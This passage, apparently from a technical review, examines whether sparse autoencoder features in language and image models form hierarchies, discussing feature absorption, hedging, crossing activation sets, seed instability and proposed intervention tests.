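If all the activation sets in an SAE formed a tree, any two that shared an input would be nested. When the features for a letter and a prefix each fire on at least 70% of the prefix's tokens, they fire together on at least 40% of them, so in a tree the pair would count as nested or merged. It could count as not nested only if the letter's feature missed more than 30% of the prefix's tokens. Among letters with a feature, this happens for about 4% of prefixes, or about 3% of all the prefix pairs in the table. But 26.8% of the pairs in the table count as not nested. In roughly 24% of all pairs, therefore, the two activation sets cross, and no exact tree can contain both features.

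Noise could explain some of these crossings, but it is unlikely to explain "tw", since only 6% of the tokens for the w feature are also in the t feature's set. This overlap is small, at about 300 tokens, but it contains most of the "tw" words. A tree that ignored it and put w and t on separate branches would place each of those words under only one of its two letters.

This result supports only limited conclusions because it concerns spelling. Every token longer than one letter has a first and a second letter, and almost any first letter can combine with many second letters. The two letters are crossing attributes, like feathers and swimming, and the human hierarchy looks like a tree only because it ignores one of them. A person who sorted words by both letters would also give "tw" two parents. Kinds of animals or professions may cross less often. The prompts also draw attention to spelling,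 and the researchers added the analysis of second letters after seeing their first results.

The selection rule affects the results for prefixes more than those for letters. When the researchers instead matched each letter with the feature that had the best F1 score, they got the same feature in 63% of cases, and still only 5% were equivalent to the letter. The best-scoring feature for a prefix typically covered only 15% of it, and in 78–89% of cases it was unrelated to the feature for the letter. The shares of merged and crossing pairs therefore depend on the rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the 70% threshold by hand and only partly checked other values.

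The problem extends beyond spelling. Weekdays and months have their own features, but these mostly lie outside the feature for "time". Across all the word lists, 59.8% of pairs were not nested. Even in the least favourable group of concepts, the larger concept's feature missed the smaller concept in only 22% of cases. By the same argument as before, a tree could account for at most about 21 of the 59.8 percentage points.

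However, this result is based on 11 pairs of categories, repeated across the 36 SAEs, and the lists contain only English words. If the weekday feature also fired on "Montag" and "lunes" but the time feature fired only on English words, the pair would fail the test even though the weekday feature had captured its concept well.

### Absorption as an overlap

Zhang and colleagues also found that the usual account of absorption, in which a child feature takes over from its parent, doesn't describe these SAEs well. In one Top-K SAE, the main feature for s misses 682 of the test tokens that start with s. On 306 of these, a single other feature carries the "starts with s" content. This feature fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a word, including "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with s, so it overlaps with the category "starts with s" but isn't a subset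 of it.

Across 31 SAEs, the researchers found 7,067 features that absorb a first letter, and none of them shared at least 70% of its tokens with the letter's main feature. This is weaker evidence against nesting than it appears, because a feature that fires in place of another will share fewer tokens with it. The features' meanings are more informative. About half of their tokens start with a different letter, and most of the features respond to particular words or stems, often together with translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Words meaning "home" are not a subcategory of words that start with h, even though they start with h in several languages.

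The relation also changes with sparsity. The researchers took features with at least half of their tokens in one letter and measured how often that letter's main feature fired at the same time. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features, the rate rose from 41% with 40 active features per token to 91% with 160 and 99% with 640. But at 640, the main feature typically fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters, so being nested inside it is no longer strong evidence about spelling.

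### Starting from the features

Agreement with human categories is better when the comparison starts from the model's features. The researchers took 269,580 features from all 36 SAEs and matched each one with the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens. To test whether the narrower feature was a kind of the broader one, they had Claude Haiku 5.5 write a short rule for each feature and apply the rules to new tokens. A pair passed if the broader rule accepted the narrower feature's tokens and the narrower rule rejected the rest.

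When the broader feature fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs passed. For example, features for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. When the broader feature fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% passed. Control pairs with an unrelated feature of the same size never passed, so the test does detect when one concept is a kind of another. But each of the three size groups had only about 40 pairs. Also, 87% of the narrower features lay under a feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Even if all the others lay under features that fired on fewer than 1%, only about 12% of the pairs overall would pass. The method also records only one broader feature for each narrower one, so it can't show whether a second exists.

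Intersections provide more direct evidence of crossing. The researchers studied 120 pairs of features that fire together at least five times as often as expected by chance. The set of tokens on which both features fire, their meet, was almost never the activation set of a single feature. In a tree, the meet of two overlapping features is always the activation set of the smaller one, so nearly all of these pairs cross.

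A short rule described 37 of the 120 meets well, with an F1 score above 0.7. In one case, one feature fired on names from antiquity, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and the other on words like "archaic" and "vintage". Their meet consisted of words about ancient times. Rules for the tokens on which only one feature of a pair fired reached that score in 1–4% of cases. Other meets had no discernible meaning, including some from pairs that fire together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

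For seven of the 37 pairs, a language model found nothing in common between the two features, and the researchers count the meets of these pairs as new concepts. One such meet, between a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs of sorting and arranging, contained verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". Counting these meets as new concepts is doubtful, because the researchers found that similar judgements did not predict how well a rule fitted. The model labelled the meet as capturing what the features shared for 38% of the meets that a rule described well and 37% of the others. The example isn't alien to people either, since anyone who has used a text editor would recognise the verbs as editing commands.

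An experiment with images gives better evidence that a combination of features can represent a concept that no single feature does. The researchers trained SAEs on photographs that included no tench, a kind of fish. A combination of Top-K features still identified tench with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when the training photographs included tench. Tench was the easiest class to separate in the underlying activations, so scores might be lower for other classes.

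Combinations of human categories rarely match combinations of SAE features. No single feature represents "capitalised and preceded by a space", and the meet of the features for the two properties fits it well in only 36% of the SAEs. When both parts of a human combination had a feature, the feature chosen for the combination had the same activation set as their meet in at most 4% of cases. These results support letting features cross rather than forcing them into a tree. They don't show that a graph in which features can have several parents also needs the additional concepts of a lattice.

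### Concepts without a word

Some mismatches may arise because a model has concepts that people lack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that some concepts belong only to people, that others belong only to machines, and that even those that seem to be shared differ on closer inspection. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in 2017, whose activity correlated reasonably well with sentiment in a standard dataset. Because the familiar name suggests that the neuron has captured the human concept, they would use a new word for it, as a reminder that its meaning still has to be worked out. The label "starts with b" is similarly misleading for the Gemma feature for b, which also activates on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox".

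The best evidence for concepts that only a machine had comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that explained its plans, and kept those that contained information missing from human games and helped another network play the same way. After four top grandmasters studied example positions with AlphaZero's moves, they found more of its moves than before.

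The study is small and compares the players only with their own earlier results. Schut and colleagues also report that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, so they are more like unfamiliar intersections of known attributes than new attributes. Language models may have fewer such concepts than AlphaZero because they learn from human text.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only its embedding, so that the model replied in a single sentence when a prompt used the word to ask for that kind of answer. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, its list included "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median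 reply of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. But the concept is brevity, which people also have, and only its connection to the word "lack" is strange. The experiment shows that models can group words differently from people, but it doesn't show that they have concepts people don't have.

One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine, as a description of a house would be if we had no word "house". A concept that lacks a word in their sense can still be easy to understand, such as "the letter near the start".

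It is therefore hard to say how many SAE features represent non-human concepts. In the Gemma experiment, 89% of the features matched no letter, prefix, leading space or capital, but those categories cover only spelling. Claude Haiku 5.5 proposed rules for 79% of a random sample of features, and the rules for 26% of the sample passed a test on new tokens. The features that did not pass might represent concepts without a name, concepts that can't be described within the 20-word limit, or nothing coherent.

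Zhang and colleagues mention another possibility, from work by Nick Cammarata. A neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats and cars looks like a mixture of two categories, but he interprets it as a detector for a shape they share. Such a neuron crosses the human categories of animals and vehicles, yet it could fit into a tree of shapes. Features are therefore evidence against a tree only if they cross each other, as those for w and t do, and not if they merely cross human categories.

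## Whether the structure belongs to the model or to the autoencoder

Whether two SAE features cross, as those for w and t do, depends on both the SAE and the model. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activation vectors accurately from few features, but the loss doesn't measure whether the model uses those features. A missing or extra parent link may therefore be a side effect of training.

### How sparsity can hide a parent

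The proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the training loss uses one parent and one child. Let f_1 be the parent's direction in the model and f_2 the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is f_1 when only the parent is present and f_1 + f_2 when both are. The child never occurs alone. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child feature absorbs:

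w_1 = f_1 − δf_2, w_2 = f_2, d_1 = f_1, d_2 = f_2 + δf_1,

where w_i and d_i are the encoder and decoder directions of feature i. When both concepts are present, the parent feature fires at strength 1 − δ and the child feature at strength 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f_1 + (f_2 + δf_1) = f_1 + f_2,

which is exact for every δ. The reconstruction is also exact when only the parent is present, so the error doesn't favour any value of δ. The sparsity cost does:

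cost = P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only).

In the four-feature experiment from the same study, the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. That gives a sparsity penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises. If an SAE fixes every decoder direction at length 1, the child feature must fire at √(1 + δ²) instead. The loss then falls only to about 0.27, but it still falls with every increase in δ.

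Absorption can reduce the L1 penalty more when a child feature has two parents. Suppose "bird", "swimmer" and whatever is specific to penguins are three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. With a separate feature for each, the L1 penalty on a penguin input is 3. If the penguin feature absorbs "bird", the penalty falls to √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41, and if it absorbs both parents, to √3 ≈ 1.73. The penguin feature would then seem to have no parents, so ordinary SAEs may understate how many features have several.

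Such a gap can come from the SAE alone, as happens with the word "short". In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 identifies words that start with s with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" it stays at zero and feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear classifier's direction for initial s, about a fifth of feature 6510's cosine. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the s direction.

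Chanin and colleagues then had the model name the word's first letter and measured its score for S minus its average score for the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero lowered this difference far more than doing the same to any other feature. After they removed the s direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore treats "short" as an s word, although a table of SAE features would list it outside the s group.

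To measure how often absorption happens, they counted tokens where the classifier recognises the first letter, all the letter's own features are at zero, and one other feature aligned with the classifier affects the answer much more than any other. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed content or where the parent still fires weakly.

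When the parent feature fires weakly, whether the parent link appears depends on the activation cut-off. In a variant of the four-feature experiment, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. The parent feature fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was present. In another variant, the parent's strength varied, and the parent feature fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the parent link in the first variant but remove it in the second.

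### How correlation can suggest a false parent

Absorption requires an SAE with room for both the parent and the child feature. If the SAE has room for only one, it makes a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging: the one feature includes part of the other concept's direction.

In one experiment, an SAE with a single feature was trained on data with two concepts. Concept A was present on 25% of inputs, and concept B was present on 20% of those inputs and no others. The feature pointed mainly towards A, but it also contained about a quarter as much of B as of A.

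A feature that points exactly at A reconstructs A perfectly when it occurs alone and leaves a squared error of 1 when B is also present, for an average error of 0.050. If the feature points along A + 0.24B instead, the error on A alone rises to 0.05, but the error on inputs with both falls to 0.55, so the average drops to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed feature fires no more often than the pure one.

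Correlation between concepts is enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. When B occurred on 20% of inputs with A and 10% of inputs without A, the feature contained some of B under a weak sparsity penalty, but not under a strong one. When B was rarer with A than without A, the feature contained a negative amount of B. An SAE with two features recovered both concepts correctly in these correlated cases.

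A hedged feature can look like a parent. Suppose a small SAE has a feature for birds but none for nests. If the bird feature points slightly towards "nest", it can fire faintly on empty nests. When any activation above zero counts as firing, the bird feature then covers most nest inputs, and a nest feature from a larger dictionary appears to be its child. Comparing directions, as Tree SAE's reconstruction score does, doesn't fully prevent this mistake, because the bird feature now has a component along "nest".

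To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, and it never reached zero. One added feature responded to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

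Changing the size of the dictionary therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more. In artificial data with one parent feature and three children, the two errors nearly cancelled when the inner dictionary's loss was weighted 0.25. On Gemma-2-2B, several benchmark scores improved when each dictionary had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. So whether a parent feature fires correctly with its children can depend on a weight that researchers choose.

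Hedging may also explain why features with several parents were most common in the smallest dictionary in AG-SAE's graph. That dictionary has 2,048 features, which is in the range where hedging was severe. If one of its features mixes several directions, the features for those directions in the larger dictionaries would fit it well as joint parents.

### Hierarchies from six kinds of SAE

Grandien and colleagues compared SAE designs directly, using only images. Before doing so, they set out what a sound hierarchy requires. They allow several parents, so the requirements don't favour a tree:

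- Each feature has a recognisable meaning.
- A child is more specific than its parent.
- The children of one parent resemble each other.
- When a child is active, its parent is active too.
- When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong.
- When a parent is active, at least one of its children often is.
- When the children fire more strongly, so does the parent.

The last requirement is meant to detect what they call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. Most of the scores use only activations. The specificity score measures how similar a feature's images are to each other. On the official class hierarchy of the image collection ImageNet, it ranked the child as more specific in 94% of pairs.

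The images came from the web. The SAEs worked on the outputs of CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions) and a middle-to-late layer of Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that received the images without any text. The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three seeds. Parents per child is the number of links divided by the number of features that have a parent.

| SAE | Features in graph | Links | Parents per child | Levels |
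|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3,011 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| EWG-SAE (groups of features with different sparsity penalties) | 974 | 2,641 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 1 (fixed) | 2.0 |
| MP-SAE (adds features one at a time) | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Leaving aside the H-SAE, whose tree is built in, the graphs come from the same embeddings and the same linking rule. The average number of parents per child still ranges from 1.5 to 3.2, so this number partly reflects the SAE. A high number doesn't mean the SAE is better, since EWG-SAE scored no better than Top-K and often slightly worse. MP-SAE reconstructed the embeddings best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11–14% for the others, but its similar features rarely fire together, so no links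 passed the test. The pattern also varies with the source of the embeddings. On Gemma-4, EWG-SAE and both Matryoshka designs averaged 2.3 parents per child.

The Top-K SAE did well on specificity and on similarity between siblings. But its parents rarely fired with any of their children, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels did better on these points and was the only one with a substantial hierarchy beyond two levels. The version with nested dictionaries mostly learned broad features, and its children weren't reliably more specific than their parents.

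The H-SAE's design made parents and children fire together, but the children were usually less specific than their parents and often had no clear meaning. This result may not apply to language, since Muchane and colleagues found many sensible subfeatures in text. In every design that produced a graph, many parents weakened as their children strengthened.

The main trends were similar for all three sources of embeddings, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come from how SAEs are trained. But some links reflect the model. One CLIP feature for "pool" had both swimming pools and billiards tables under it. The two look nothing alike, and the researchers attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for both.

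### A harder test with known features

Parent links are informative only if the SAE's features are close to the model's own. The SAE's features were close to the true ones in the small artificial examples, but those examples had only a few true features, all at right angles to each other. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) followed a harder protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time. The features formed 128 pairs, and the share of pairs in which one feature was the other's parent varied from none to all.

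None of 200 ReLU SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a feature that merged two of them. A true feature counted as recovered only if it had its own SAE feature with a cosine of at least 0.95. At the best setting, the SAEs recovered an average of only 3.6% of the true features. For a typical true feature, the closest SAE feature had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.7. The SAEs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their density of active features was 10 to 28 times the true density.

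Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing. A faster training method produced the same result in 3,300 more runs, although a third of them used only 128 features and so couldn't have recovered all 256. The share of nested pairs made little difference, but nested children were also much rarer than other features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

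A parent-child graph built from such an SAE would describe relations between mixtures, and researchers could not detect this from the SAE's low reconstruction error. But these SAEs were far less sparse than those researchers use on language models. Between 23% and 48% of their features were active on an average input, compared with about 0.4% in the Gemma SAE with an L0 of 59. Plascencia also tested only one SAE design and one random set of feature directions, so the result shows that this failure is possible, but not that it is common in practice.

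### Random models and different seeds

Another control is to train SAEs on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from such models get automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. An easily labelled feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

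The same could be true of parent links. A random model still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find features for particular words, and their activation sets may nest or cross because of how the words occur in the text. Other links should disappear. For example, nothing in a random model gives "sand" and "sun" a shared direction for their first letter, so a feature for initial s should be hard to find. Running the same search for parents on a trained and a random model would show how many links depend on what the model has learned. It isn't clear that anyone has done this.

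SAEs trained on the same model also differ from each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more stable than Top-K SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

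The features that don't recur seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. They still reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, so they aren't pure noise, but each SAE divides those subspaces into features differently. Two SAEs could therefore assign different parents to a child while representing the same underlying structure.

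This makes it harder to check whether parent sets recur. If each feature had a 30% chance of recurring, independently of the others, a child and its single parent would both recur 9% of the time, and a child and its three parents only 0.8% of the time. The real figures are probably higher, since broad parent features are unlikely to be among the rare, unstable ones. Even so, sets with several parents would recur less often than single links that are equally real. A fair test would include only sets whose features all have a match in the other SAE, and check whether their links recur. Grandien and colleagues found that the size of their graphs was stable across seeds, but two graphs of the same size can contain different links.

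Benchmark scores can vary even for a single SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated each evaluation in the SAEBench suite five times on a Gemma SAE with 65,000 features. Classification accuracy varied by 0.2%. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work. Its scores varied by 16–39% when it removed only a few features. In some settings, this score and a related one for removing spurious concepts got worse with more SAE training. Chanin and colleagues had used both scores to compare weights for Matryoshka SAEs and couldn't fully explain why the two scores disagreed. They trained ten SAEs per weight and saw improvements on other measures too, so their result doesn't depend on these scores alone.

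### What would separate the explanations

Repeating the search for parents with different dictionary sizes and SAE designs would be more informative than changing only the seed. Larger dictionaries reduce hedging but worsen absorption, so a false parent caused by hedging should fade in larger dictionaries, while a parent lost to absorption should reappear in smaller ones. A link that persists at 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, in both ReLU and Top-K SAEs, would be hard to attribute to either error.

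The closest existing result is Zhang and colleagues' finding that prefixes such as "tw" fall under the features for two letters. Their analysis pools SAEs of different designs and sizes, so one prefix could have its two parents in one SAE and another prefix in a different SAE. The features also blur the difference between first and second letters, which the model's activations preserve. If the features captured that difference exactly, "tw" would still have two parents, but they would be "first letter t" and "second letter w".

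Finding the same link in several SAEs can't show that the model uses it, because every SAE may make the same mistake. Showing that requires an intervention, which could follow the design of the experiment on "short". Suppose a graph places "penguin" under both "bird" and "swimmer". A researcher could choose one prediction that depends on each parent, such as "feathers" for "bird" and "dive" for "swimmer", and one that is specific to penguins, such as "Antarctica". They could then remove one parent's direction from the activations on sentences about penguins and measure all three predictions.

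Setting the parent feature to zero isn't enough. On "short", the s feature was already at zero, and the s direction was in the child feature. The researcher therefore has to remove the parent's direction from the child's contribution as well. If the graph is right, the results should look roughly like this:

| Direction removed | "feathers" | "dive" | "Antarctica" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | falls | little change | little change |
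| swimmer | little change | falls | little change |
| both | falls | falls | little change |

If "bird" were the only parent, removing "swimmer" should have no more effect than removing an unrelated feature that fires as often and is as close to the penguin direction. If the penguin feature only combined its two parents, removing both would leave nothing specific to penguins, and "Antarctica" would fall too. The test can therefore distinguish a true child from a composed feature, which AG-SAE's selection criteria can't always do.

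Chanin and colleagues ran the single-parent version for first letters. Shen and colleagues' interventions added or removed one feature at a time and didn't test parent sets. It isn't clear whether anyone has tried the two-parent version. Its results would depend on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the first-letter test stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word has little effect.
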